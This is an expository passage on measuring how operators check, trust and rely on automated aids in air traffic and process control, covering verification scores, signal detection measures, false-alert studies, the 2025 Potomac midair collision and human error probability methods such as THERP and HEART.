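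In the 1990s, Brian Hilburn, Peter Jorna and their colleagues at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, used simulations of Dutch airspace to test a tool that suggested descent paths for arriving aircraft. They compared having the tool on all the time with having it come on only when traffic became heavy. They measured the size of controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to shrink with it. By these measures, workload was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

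Such signals are continuous and need no answer from the controller, so they avoid the interruptions that ATWIT and SAGAT cause. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, so a brighter display can be mistaken for an easier task. The signals also show only how hard a controller is working. A controller concentrating on the wrong pair of aircraft has wide pupils too, so pupil size has to be interpreted together with the record of gaze direction.

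### Counting the checks

In laboratory simulations of process control, researchers can record attention more simply by hiding every reading until the operator asks for it. The log of requests then lists exactly what the operator looked up, so researchers need no camera and don't have to guess which label the operator's eyes were resting on.

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin did this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. When one develops a fault, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the cause and suggests a repair. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs needed to check the diagnosis are hidden. A click reveals one of them for ten seconds. For every diagnosis the researchers listed the readings that a person would need to confirm it, and then calculated

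verification score = needed readings opened ÷ needed readings.

An operator who opens three of the five needed readings scores 0.6.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on the simulation and warned all of them that the aid might fail. Half of them also experienced failures in training, when the aid missed two of ten faults. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and a later one, and misdiagnosed the last.

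On average, participants opened 60 per cent of the readings they needed to check the aid's nine correct diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of them followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89 per cent of the needed readings for the earlier diagnoses, and those who followed it had opened 49 per cent. This is better evidence than a detection rate alone, because the researchers measured checking while the aid was still right, and the people who later went wrong had checked less than those who didn't.

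Students who had experienced silent failures in training, where the aid raised no alarm for a fault, opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute against 14 for other students. They did not check its diagnoses any more carefully. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, false diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly but not to watch more closely when no alarm was showing. Operators seem to learn separately how far to rely on a tool's silence and how far to believe its advice, so an evaluation that stages only one kind of failure tests only one of these.

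The missed faults also show how quickly staged failures become less informative. At the first failure, 80 per cent of the students who had only received a warning failed to respond in time, against 18 per cent of those who had met such failures in training. By the second, only 22 per cent of the warned students failed to respond in time, because the first had taught them to watch. Each participant therefore provides about one observation of how an unsuspecting operator behaves, and the study had only about ten such participants. Eight misses out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 44 and 97 per cent. Running more failures per person adds data only about operators who are already on their guard.

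Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a later version of the simulation with 88 students who had all passed a test of finding faults without help. Half of them received a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. After a run of five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one. The length of the correct run made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected students to check less and less as correct diagnoses accumulated.

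In the groups with the long run, an early failure led students to open more of the needed readings, 97 per cent against 92, but had no significant effect on how long they took to accept or reject a diagnosis. An evaluator who measured only that time would have missed the difference.

Of the 11 students who followed the false advice, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened every one. To find out why, the researchers had stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and how they related to each other. Four of the five seem to have gone through the checks with little or no awareness of what was on the screen. The fifth seems to have seen the contradiction and sided with the machine anyway. Verification scores and eye trackers both count looking at a reading as checking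 it, so they wrongly credit students like these with checking.

AutoCAMS doesn't fully meet Moray and Inagaki's objection either. The Berlin researchers cite their work, and the list of needed readings is a calculated standard of the kind they asked for, but it doesn't show that a complete check is worth making every time. After nine correct diagnoses in a row, with two other tasks running, an operator who opens 60 per cent of the readings might be using their time sensibly. The researchers can fairly reply that they had warned participants to cross-check the aid, so a shortfall is a failure to follow instructions even if it was a sensible use of time. A plant that wants the same measure has to decide whether it cares about following instructions or using time well, because requiring full verification of every diagnosis gives a clear standard but may waste the crew's time.

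### Operators who differ

The ideal number of looks also varies from person to person. In the example with the 250-minute display, every look caused the same loss, but someone who switches easily between tasks loses less by glancing away from the traffic than someone who needs several seconds to resume. If one person loses half as much per look as another, an ideal monitor with that person's smaller loss would miss 25 per cent of the failures instead of 50.

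*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether a person's ability to multi-task changes what they gain and lose by supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. In a study on a similar question, presented in the poster *One size fits one* (2019), participants first did a set of cognitive tasks, from which the researchers derived a single multi-tasking score. Participants then accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on and dealt with conflicts, with automation or by hand, and answered questions such as which aircraft was at the same level as another. The researchers predicted that the benefit of automation would depend on the multi-tasking score.

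An average over all operators can hide such a pattern. If a tool helps weak multi-taskers and slightly hinders strong ones, the average may show a small benefit that describes neither group. The problem is worse in air traffic control because selection tests and training remove many people who cannot juggle several tasks, so a tool that helps a mixed group of volunteers may help controllers much less. The evaluator needs to measure multi-tasking ability directly in the people who will use the tool, and compare each person's checking with what would be ideal for that person.

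## Measuring calibration: when operators follow the automation and when they should

A controller who has checked the right information still has to decide whether to believe the tool, and may follow bad advice or reject good advice. Evaluators can score this decision against the one that makes the best use of the same information, but first they need to know how often the tool is right.

### How often an alert is real

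For each pair of aircraft, a conflict predictor either raises an alert or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. If the aircraft are in conflict, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If they would have passed safely, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real conflicts that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe pairs that raise one.

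A tool could achieve a perfect hit rate by raising an alert for every pair, so neither rate means much alone. Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. It converts 50 per cent to 0, 84 per cent to about 1 and 95 per cent to about 1.645. A tool with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. A tool that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0.

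Most of this tool's alerts may be false even though its d′ of 3.29 is high. Suppose it examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. On average, it detects 9.5 of the 10 conflicts and raises false alarms for 49.5 of the 990 safe pairs. Only 16 per cent of these 59 alerts are real. The tool gives no alert for the other 941 pairs, which include half a conflict on average, so about one in 1,900 pairs without an alert is a missed conflict.

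Designers can change these figures by moving the tool's alert threshold, without improving the tool. Each row below has the same d′ and 10 conflicts in 1,000 pairs.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Alerts that are real | How often silence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 15 | 53% | 1 in 490 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 99% | 17% | 176 | 6% | 1 in 8,200 |

In the third volume of EUROCONTROL's guidelines on trust, Kelly (2003) advised designers to make misses as rare as possible, especially misses of conflicts that the controller can plainly see. But Kelly warned that reducing misses produces more false alarms, which make a tool look incompetent and lead operators to ignore it or switch it off.

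### Compliance and reliance

In 2001 the warnings researcher Joachim Meyer argued that compliance and reliance are different behaviours. Compliance means acting when the tool raises an alert, and reliance means leaving things alone while it is silent. For the tool in the middle row, compliance should depend on the 16 per cent, and reliance on the 1 in 1,900.

The tool gives about five false alarms for every real conflict it flags. Acting on every alert is therefore worthwhile if ignoring a real conflict is more than five times as bad as giving a pilot an unnecessary instruction. It is far worse than that, so a controller should take every alert seriously even though most are false. The decision is harder for pairs of aircraft the tool doesn't flag. A controller would have to check about 1,900 of these pairs to find one missed conflict, so checking them is worthwhile only if missing a conflict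 is more than 1,900 times as bad as the distraction of a check. A sensible controller might act on nearly every alert and also rely heavily on the tool when it gives no alert, and a single trust rating can't represent both.

According to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust in people and machines, participants in Meyer's experiments were more cautious with automation that warned of a hazard than with automation that indicated everything was normal. They were even more cautious when the warning was built into the display they were monitoring.

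### The best a pair could do

An evaluator who has measured a controller and a tool separately can calculate how well they would do together if they combined their evidence perfectly. If their errors are independent,

d′ joint = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The ideal pair adds the evidence from the operator and the automation, weighting each by its own d′. The average totals for conflicts and for safe aircraft pairs then differ by d′₁² + d′₂², and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula for the pair's combined d′, √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

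If a controller has a d′ of 2 and a tool has a d′ of 3, their ideal combined d′ is √(4 + 9) = 3.61. In a test where half the aircraft pairs are in conflict and both kinds of error are equally bad, the controller alone would be right 84 per cent of the time, the tool alone 93 per cent and the ideal combination 96 per cent.

Now suppose that the real pair scores 92 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, which is a d′ of 2.69. The tool has helped, since the controller alone had a d′ of 2, but the controller would have done better by copying the tool. Researchers often express the shortfall from the ideal as an efficiency, the squared ratio of observed to ideal d′, which here is (2.69 ÷ 3.61)², or about 56 per cent.

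The ideal is too demanding if the controller and the tool make the same mistakes, for example because both use an outdated flight plan, or if the tool gives only an alert or silence, because the controller then can't tell a strong alert from a marginal one. With such a tool, the controller does best by requiring less evidence of their own after an alert and more after a silence. For the same controller and tool, this strategy reaches a d′ of about 3.3. An evaluator who expected the ideal 3.61 would be blaming the controller for information that the display left out.

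*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* made this comparison in an experiment where the aid did supply the extra information. Participants made yes-or-no judgements, and on each trial the aid gave its judgement with an estimate of how certain it was. The researchers compared the results with models of how people might combine the two judgements, ranging from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. Even with an aid whose d′ was 3, participants performed close to the least efficient models, and they used the aid's judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. The researchers concluded that participants were making far too little use of the aid. An evaluator who only staged failures could detect over-reliance but would miss this under-use, because someone who ignores a good aid catches its errors easily.

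### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See collected examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The review defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator may trust a tool but not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

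Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a tool. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the tool's capabilities. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the tool's level of capability. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions of the tool separately (functional specificity) or adjusts that trust as the tool's capability changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

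An operator's average estimate of a tool's reliability can look well calibrated even when resolution is poor. Suppose a conflict predictor is right for 95 per cent of level pairs, 80 per cent of pairs with one aircraft climbing and 60 per cent of pairs in bad weather, and a controller estimates these rates as 80, 78 and 76 per cent. The controller's average is 78, almost the same as the tool's. But the tool's accuracy varies by 35 points across the three cases while the controller's estimates vary by only 4, so the controller will use the tool too little for level pairs and too much in bad weather.

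How often an operator should follow a tool depends on what else the operator knows, so an evaluator can't work out the right rate of use from the tool's reliability alone. For example, if a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and the operator has no other information, following it every time gives 80 per cent correct answers. Following it on a random 80 per cent of occasions and doing the opposite on the rest gives only 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

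People who say they trust automation may not be the most likely to misuse it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of the failures of an automated monitor with constant reliability, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See offer the untested hypothesis that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

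### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on how trust changes used the simulated milk pasteuriser. The operator ran two pumps and a heater, and could switch each between automatic and manual control at any time. In John Lee and Neville Moray's first experiment, participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. The researchers made a pump respond wrongly on trials 26 and 40.

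In the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. Lee and See add that trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered, but with a lasting fault it kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. A simple equation describes this pattern by moving trust, on each trial, part of the way towards the level that the machine's current behaviour warrants.

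For example, suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10, a fault lowers the appropriate level to 2, and each trial closes 30 per cent of the gap. Trust falls to 6.2, then 4.9, then 4.1. If a repair then restores the appropriate level to 8, three good trials raise trust only to 6.6. An evaluator who asks for a rating immediately after the fault will find that trust is too high, and one who asks soon after the repair will find that it is too low. Either result can occur even when the operator is adjusting trust in the right direction.

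Whether operators used the automation depended on their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to control the plant by hand, as well as on their trust. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The model included trust, self-confidence, each operator's fixed bias and carry-over from one trial to the next, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less than those percentages. Results were similar in the third experiment, which used different faults, and the fixed biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

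An evaluator who measures only trust could easily miss the effect of self-confidence. Two operators who both rate their trust in a tool at 6 may behave differently because one rates their own skill at 4 and the other at 8. Kelly notes that operators lose trust in a tool when it makes errors, and lose self-confidence through bad experiences of their own, such as near misses.

In 1996 Muir and Moray found a strong positive correlation between trust and use in the same kind of plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and controlled the rest by hand. They also monitored trusted automation less, as did operators in Lee's fourth experiment. Neither result shows over-reliance, because neither was compared with a calculated ideal level of monitoring.

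Trust is slower to adjust when operators monitor the automation less. In the pasteuriser, an operator who switched to manual control could no longer see how the automatic controller would have behaved. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. It may also explain why operators tended to go fully automatic or fully manual. A small initial difference in trust leads one person to switch the automation on and another to leave it off, and only the first gets evidence that might raise trust.

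Lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of a recommendation whose reliability changed over 300 trials. *Most people don't trust automation*, a Dalhousie University blog post on what appears to be the same research, reports that users' trust kept falling even as reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. They saw every recommendation, yet by the end they distrusted an aid that was always right, so their trust was very poorly calibrated.

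### How reliable a tool has to be

Real users can do worse with an aid than without one. An ideal user never would, because the formula for d′ joint never gives less than the higher of the user's d′ and the aid's. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid stops helping. They collected 16 studies with 35 comparisons between people using an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored most comparisons 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 otherwise. The line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

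Many later writers have treated 70 per cent as a rule, but the evidence for it is weak. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies, nine of them from the original set. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure a difference relative to the spread of the results and, unlike significance, do not depend on how much data a study collected. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, with a confidence interval from 39 to 72. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the researchers could not have calculated a crossover.

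Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control. Most tested people who were not experts in the task and had plenty of room to improve. Rein and colleagues suggested that experienced controllers already perform so well that even an aid that is 80 or 90 per cent reliable might worsen their performance.

A single reliability figure also doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students in a flight simulation one of two aids, both right 60 per cent of the time. One caught every event but raised false alarms in 80 per cent of the cases where nothing was wrong. The other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20 per cent of events. Compared with having no aid, the aid prone to false alarms made performance much worse (effect sizes of −2.23 and −2.37, where 0.8 counts as large), while the aid prone to misses had no statistically significant effect.

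The FAA wanted the 70 per cent figure, or a better one, to decide whether to show its conflict predictor's alerts on the main radar display. Rein and colleagues found that they couldn't agree on how reliable the predictor was. For one test, FAA engineers shifted recorded Chicago traffic in time to create conflicts, then counted every pair of aircraft that came within 30 miles and 5,000 feet of each other, about 11,000 in all. They excluded flights well off their routes.

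| Measure | Chicago result |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | 98.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.3% |
| Alerts that were real | 24.5% |
| Reliability, counting all correct rejections | 94.8% |
| Reliability, counting no correct rejections | 24.4% |

The same tool passes the 70 per cent test easily or fails it badly, depending on whether its silence about aircraft that no controller would worry about counts as correct. The measure d′ has the same weakness. These rates give a d′ of about 3.9. Suppose that only a tenth of the safe pairs were close enough to interest a controller, and that all the false alarms came from that tenth. The false-alarm rate among those pairs would be 53 per cent, and d′ would fall to about 2.2. The share of alerts that are real would stay at 24.5 per cent, because it doesn't depend on correct rejections.

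That makes it the easiest of these measures to explain to a controller. In the engineers' tests on Washington traffic, improving the predictor reduced false alarms from about nine to four for each real alert. Rein and colleagues thought this measure the most promising, but across their 12 studies it did not reliably predict whether an aid helped. They recommended asking controllers which encounters they would want an alert for, then testing different levels of accuracy in realistic simulations of air traffic control.

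### Crying wolf

If most alerts are false, controllers might learn to ignore the real ones. Between 2002 and 2006 the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated 11 accidents in which it concluded that controllers had missed an alert or not acted on it properly. Some involved warnings that an aircraft was too low. Others involved Conflict Alert, an older and simpler tool than the predictor, which uses only the aircraft's current speed and heading to warn of a loss of separation two or three minutes ahead.

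The FAA responded by studying what controllers do about these alerts on ordinary days. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched radio recordings to 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts in en route airspace. None of those cases ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get too close. In 67 per cent of the conflicts where controllers did act, they acted before the alert.

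Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts were nuisances, which met the tool's criteria but gave controllers nothing useful. They warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers. They recommended making alerts more prominent as a situation becomes more urgent, and adding a suppression function that works like a snooze button.

Their figures also show why an evaluator can't measure compliance by counting responses. If a controller has already told one aircraft to turn, an alert about that aircraft adds nothing, and the controller is right not to respond. The evaluator needs to know how likely a conflict is given both the alert and what the controller already knows, but radar data don't record what the controller knows.

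Wickens, who had commented on that analysis, then looked for desensitisation directly. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts from American en route centres. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. If false alerts led controllers to ignore real ones, centres with more false alerts should have had slower or fewer responses to true alerts. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true or that responses came later. Controllers often acted before the alert. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that losses of separation were no more frequent where false alerts were more common.

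The researchers concluded that the FAA had no need to change the alert's algorithm substantially. That is reasonable for these centres, but it doesn't show that false alarms have no effect on controllers. The comparison covered five facilities and about 270 true alerts, or roughly 54 per centre, so it could have missed a modest drop in compliance. Even at the worst centre, more than four in ten alerts were real. The proportion can be much lower elsewhere. In West African upper airspace, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), expert reviewers classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, so a controller there could go months without seeing a real one.

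One worrying result in the American data was that controllers relied on the alerting system more and complied with it less when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise. They seem to have been less likely to act before an alert and less likely to respond to one, even though these are the conflicts where they most need help. Wickens and colleagues suggested adapting the system for such conflicts.

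### Separating two kinds of loss

Recent research on AI advice also has to determine when someone should have followed a recommendation. The field has several overlapping terms for trusting or relying on advice when one should, including "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance", all keywords in the systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024). Many experimenters ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and count how often they switch to it. This count is hard to interpret because someone who switches half the time may be switching when they should or when they shouldn't.

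In 2024 Ziyang Guo, Jessica Hullman and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgement. They compare the person's results with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They then split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

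Imagine 100 cases in which a controller and a predictor disagree about whether two aircraft are in conflict.

| Aircraft | Cases | Tool right | Controller right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| One climbing | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A rational controller who knew this record would follow the tool for level pairs, overrule it when one aircraft was climbing, and be right in 84 cases. The actual controller follows the tool in half of the level pairs and half of the climbing pairs, and is right in 50 cases. A controller who also followed it 50 times, but only for level pairs, would be right in 76. Of the 34-case difference between the rational and actual controllers, following the tool 50 times instead of 60 accounts for 8 cases, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 26.

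Encouraging this controller to trust the tool more would recover few of the lost cases. Training on where the tool is weak, or a display that marks climbing aircraft as less certain, might recover many more. In Lee and See's terms, the controller's calibration is nearly right but the specificity is poor. The new measure adds an estimate of how many cases are lost to miscalibration and how many to poor specificity. A 2025 extension of the approach estimates how much each party could gain from information that only the other was using.

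The measure requires a record of what the person would have decided without the tool. Laboratory participants can answer before they see the advice, but controllers in a busy sector can't do this for every pair of aircraft, and committing to an answer first might improve their judgement in a way that ordinary work would not. The alternative is to have other controllers work the same recorded traffic without the tool. This shows how an average controller would judge each pair, but not which advice a particular controller was right to overrule.

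## Analysing error: classifying what went wrong and estimating how often it will

A calibration score shows how much of a tool's help an operator wastes, but a regulator deciding whether to license a reactor or approve a new control centre wants to know how often accidents will happen. The decision usually depends on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to operate. In nuclear power, that argument includes a calculation of accident frequency. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years and the crew must then close a valve. If they don't, a backup system takes over, and it fails 1 time in 100. If the crew fails 1 time in 100, the accident happens once in a million years. If the crew fails 1 time in 10, it happens once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of the pipe and the backup from service records, and they need a comparable figure for the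 crew.

A count of past errors is a poor guide to future errors unless someone knows why they happened. If controllers missed twenty alerts last year, a redesigned display might remove one cause of those misses and leave another. Reliability engineers therefore classify errors before they estimate how often new ones will occur.

### From the visible error to the mental one

Shorrock and Kirwan (2002), in *Development and application of a human error identification tool*, describe TRACEr, a scheme for classifying controllers' errors in British air traffic control. They developed it after rating six existing techniques and judging that these were too hard to use or took too little account of the conditions in which controllers work. They drew on incidents from 1996 to 1999, interviews with about 30 controllers, and large simulations.

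An investigator using TRACEr splits an incident into separate errors and makes up to eight entries for each.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task that failed | Monitoring the radar |
| Information involved | An aircraft's altitude |
| Circumstances | Complex traffic |
| Visible error | Action omitted |
| Mental function that failed | Late visual detection |
| Psychological mechanism | Attention fixed on one part of the display |
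| How the error came to light | The controller saw its result |
| How the controller recovered | Changed the plan |

The investigator can stop classifying an error when the evidence runs out. Radar and radio recordings usually establish the visible error, but identifying the mental function involved often depends on what the controller remembers.

Shorrock and Kirwan give the example of a controller who does not respond to a visual alert. The visible error is an omission, but the controller may have been looking elsewhere and never seen the alert, or may have seen it and wrongly assumed it was false. A brighter alert might fix the first problem but not the second, which calls for fewer false alarms.

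Engineers can also use the scheme to predict errors. They break a planned task into steps, go through the list of visible errors at each step, and keep the credible ones. For each, they work out which mental function would fail and how the controller might recover. Shorrock and Kirwan used TRACEr both to analyse past errors and to predict new ones when assessing proposals to reduce the separation between aircraft in unregulated British airspace. They argued that a scheme used only for prediction stops reflecting real work, and that applying it to incidents as well continually tests and corrects it.

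EUROCONTROL developed a similar scheme, HERA, and then worked with the FAA to combine it with the system American investigators were using. The result, HERA-JANUS, takes the investigator through much the same sequence, from what the controller did, to which mental function failed and how, to the task and conditions at the time. In 2003 Isaac, Lyons and colleagues ran two exercises to validate it, partly to test whether different analysts would classify an incident the same way. *Validation of the JANUS technique* (Pounds and Isaac, 2003) compared its value with that of existing investigation methods.

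Analysts need to classify errors consistently, because otherwise a trend in the statistics may reflect a change of investigator. This is hard to achieve. When Nikki Olsen and Shorrock later tested a military system related to the American one on air traffic incidents, people coding the same incident often chose different categories. Shorrock and Kirwan had foreseen this problem. A long list of narrow categories captures more of what happened, but analysts apply it less consistently than a short list of broad ones.

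### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), contains enough detail to classify the controller's part in the accident.

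One controller was handling both the airport's aeroplanes and the helicopters passing through, on separate radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other's transmissions. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was circling to land on runway 33. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported it in sight and asked for visual separation, which would make the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear by eye, and the controller approved. The NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft, one of several sets of lights approaching from the south.

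A conflict alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds later the controller asked the Army helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds after that told them to pass behind it. One of the crew's pilots pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked most of it. The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The alert stopped 7 seconds before the collision and restarted only at impact.

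The controller never issued a safety alert, the standard warning that gives the other aircraft's position and, where possible, tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB concluded that either crew could have avoided the collision with such an alert. Its investigators did not use TRACEr, but their findings provide most of the entries for three of the controller's errors.

| | No warning to the jet about the helicopter | Late recognition of the conflict | A question in place of a safety alert |
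|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | Information not transmitted | Action too late | Incomplete information transmitted |
| Mental function | Memory for a planned action | Projection of the flight paths | Decision |
| Likely mechanism | Other urgent tasks intervened | Expected the helicopter to keep clear, as it had said it would | Chose the reply that needed least thought |
| Circumstances | Two control positions combined, up to 12 aircraft | Routine use of visual separation, darkness | Seconds to act, an alert that gave no indication of severity |

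The right-hand column shows the limits of counting responses to alerts. This controller responded quickly, so a tally of answered and unanswered alerts would record a success. Neither of the explanations in Shorrock and Kirwan's example applies, because the controller noticed the problem and treated it as real. The controller chose the wrong response, and the NTSB's explanation is that asking a question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert, which requires a position, a distance and an action.

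It is also unclear how much the alert contributed. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during a normal scan, but also reported seeing, after the alert began, that the helicopter was "way closer" than it should have been. An investigator has to choose between these accounts to record how the error was detected.

Alerts were common in this tower. They could be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions during the previous half hour, though some alerts lasted through several transmissions. Controllers told investigators that they often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths. The software has three ways of detecting a conflict but gives the same signal for all of them, so the controller has to work out how serious each one is. The NTSB cited the estimate by Allendoerfer and colleagues that more than four in five alerts are nuisances, and recommended that alerts indicate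 severity.

That is a sensible change, but there is little evidence that earlier alerts had slowed the controller's reaction. Six seconds is fast for someone in the middle of another radio exchange. The NTSB cited a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. The undifferentiated alert more plausibly affected what the controller said. A signal reserved for imminent collisions might have prompted the full warning.

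Other people in the tower could have caught the error. An assistant controller was writing down helicopter movements when the alert sounded, and the supervisor, who had been working for more than four hours, did not recall hearing it. But the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. In a scheme built around the controller's mental functions, such facts fit only under "circumstances".

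### Putting a number on it

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest widely used method for estimating human error probabilities. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), from which TRACEr takes much of its list of visible errors. An analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or selecting a switch, looks up an error probability for each step, and adjusts it for factors such as stress and experience. The analyst then combines these probabilities, allowing for the chance that someone catches an error in time. The handbook's standard curve gives a crew a 1 in 10 chance of failing to diagnose an unusual event within 10 minutes, 1 in 100 within 20 and 1 in 1,000 within 30. These figures are based more on expert judgement than on observed failures.

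THERP also accounts for dependence between people's errors. If one person has already made an error, a colleague checking the work is more likely to make it too, so the analyst adjusts the checker's normal error probability using one of five levels of dependence. Swain and Guttmann designed this calculation for people, but it can be extended to the controller and conflict predictor in the earlier example, where the tool misses 5 conflicts in 100 and the controller alone misses 4.

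| Dependence | Controller's chance of missing what the tool missed | With N = 0.04 | Conflicts missed by the pair, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.04 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.18 | 9 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.52 | 26 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The controller alone would miss 40 per 1,000, so the tool helps at every level except the last. But the result varies 25-fold with a choice the analyst makes by judgement. Experiments that stage tool failures could replace that judgement with a measurement.

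HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed it in the 1980s, and *Human Factors Integration in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Enterkin and Goillau, 2000) includes it in EUROCONTROL's catalogue of human factors tools. The analyst picks the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with its own error probability, then picks the conditions that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies.

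error probability = generic probability × product of [(maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

Suppose an operator is returning a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking. The generic error probability for this task is 0.003. The operator is short of time, which can multiply the error probability by up to 11, and the analyst judges the shortage to be 0.4 of the worst case. The multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, so the error probability is 0.003 × 5 = 0.015, or about 1 in 67. If the analyst had judged the proportion to be 0.2, the result would be 0.009, and at 0.8 it would be 0.027.

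HEART multiplies the error probability again for each further condition, which assumes that each one raises the risk by the same proportion whatever other conditions are present. Edwards (2013), in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control*, found that such conditions tend to occur together in controllers' work and may combine to lower performance, whereas most earlier research had studied them one at a time. HEART's maximum effects might therefore count some of the same harm twice, or miss harm that arises only when two conditions occur together.

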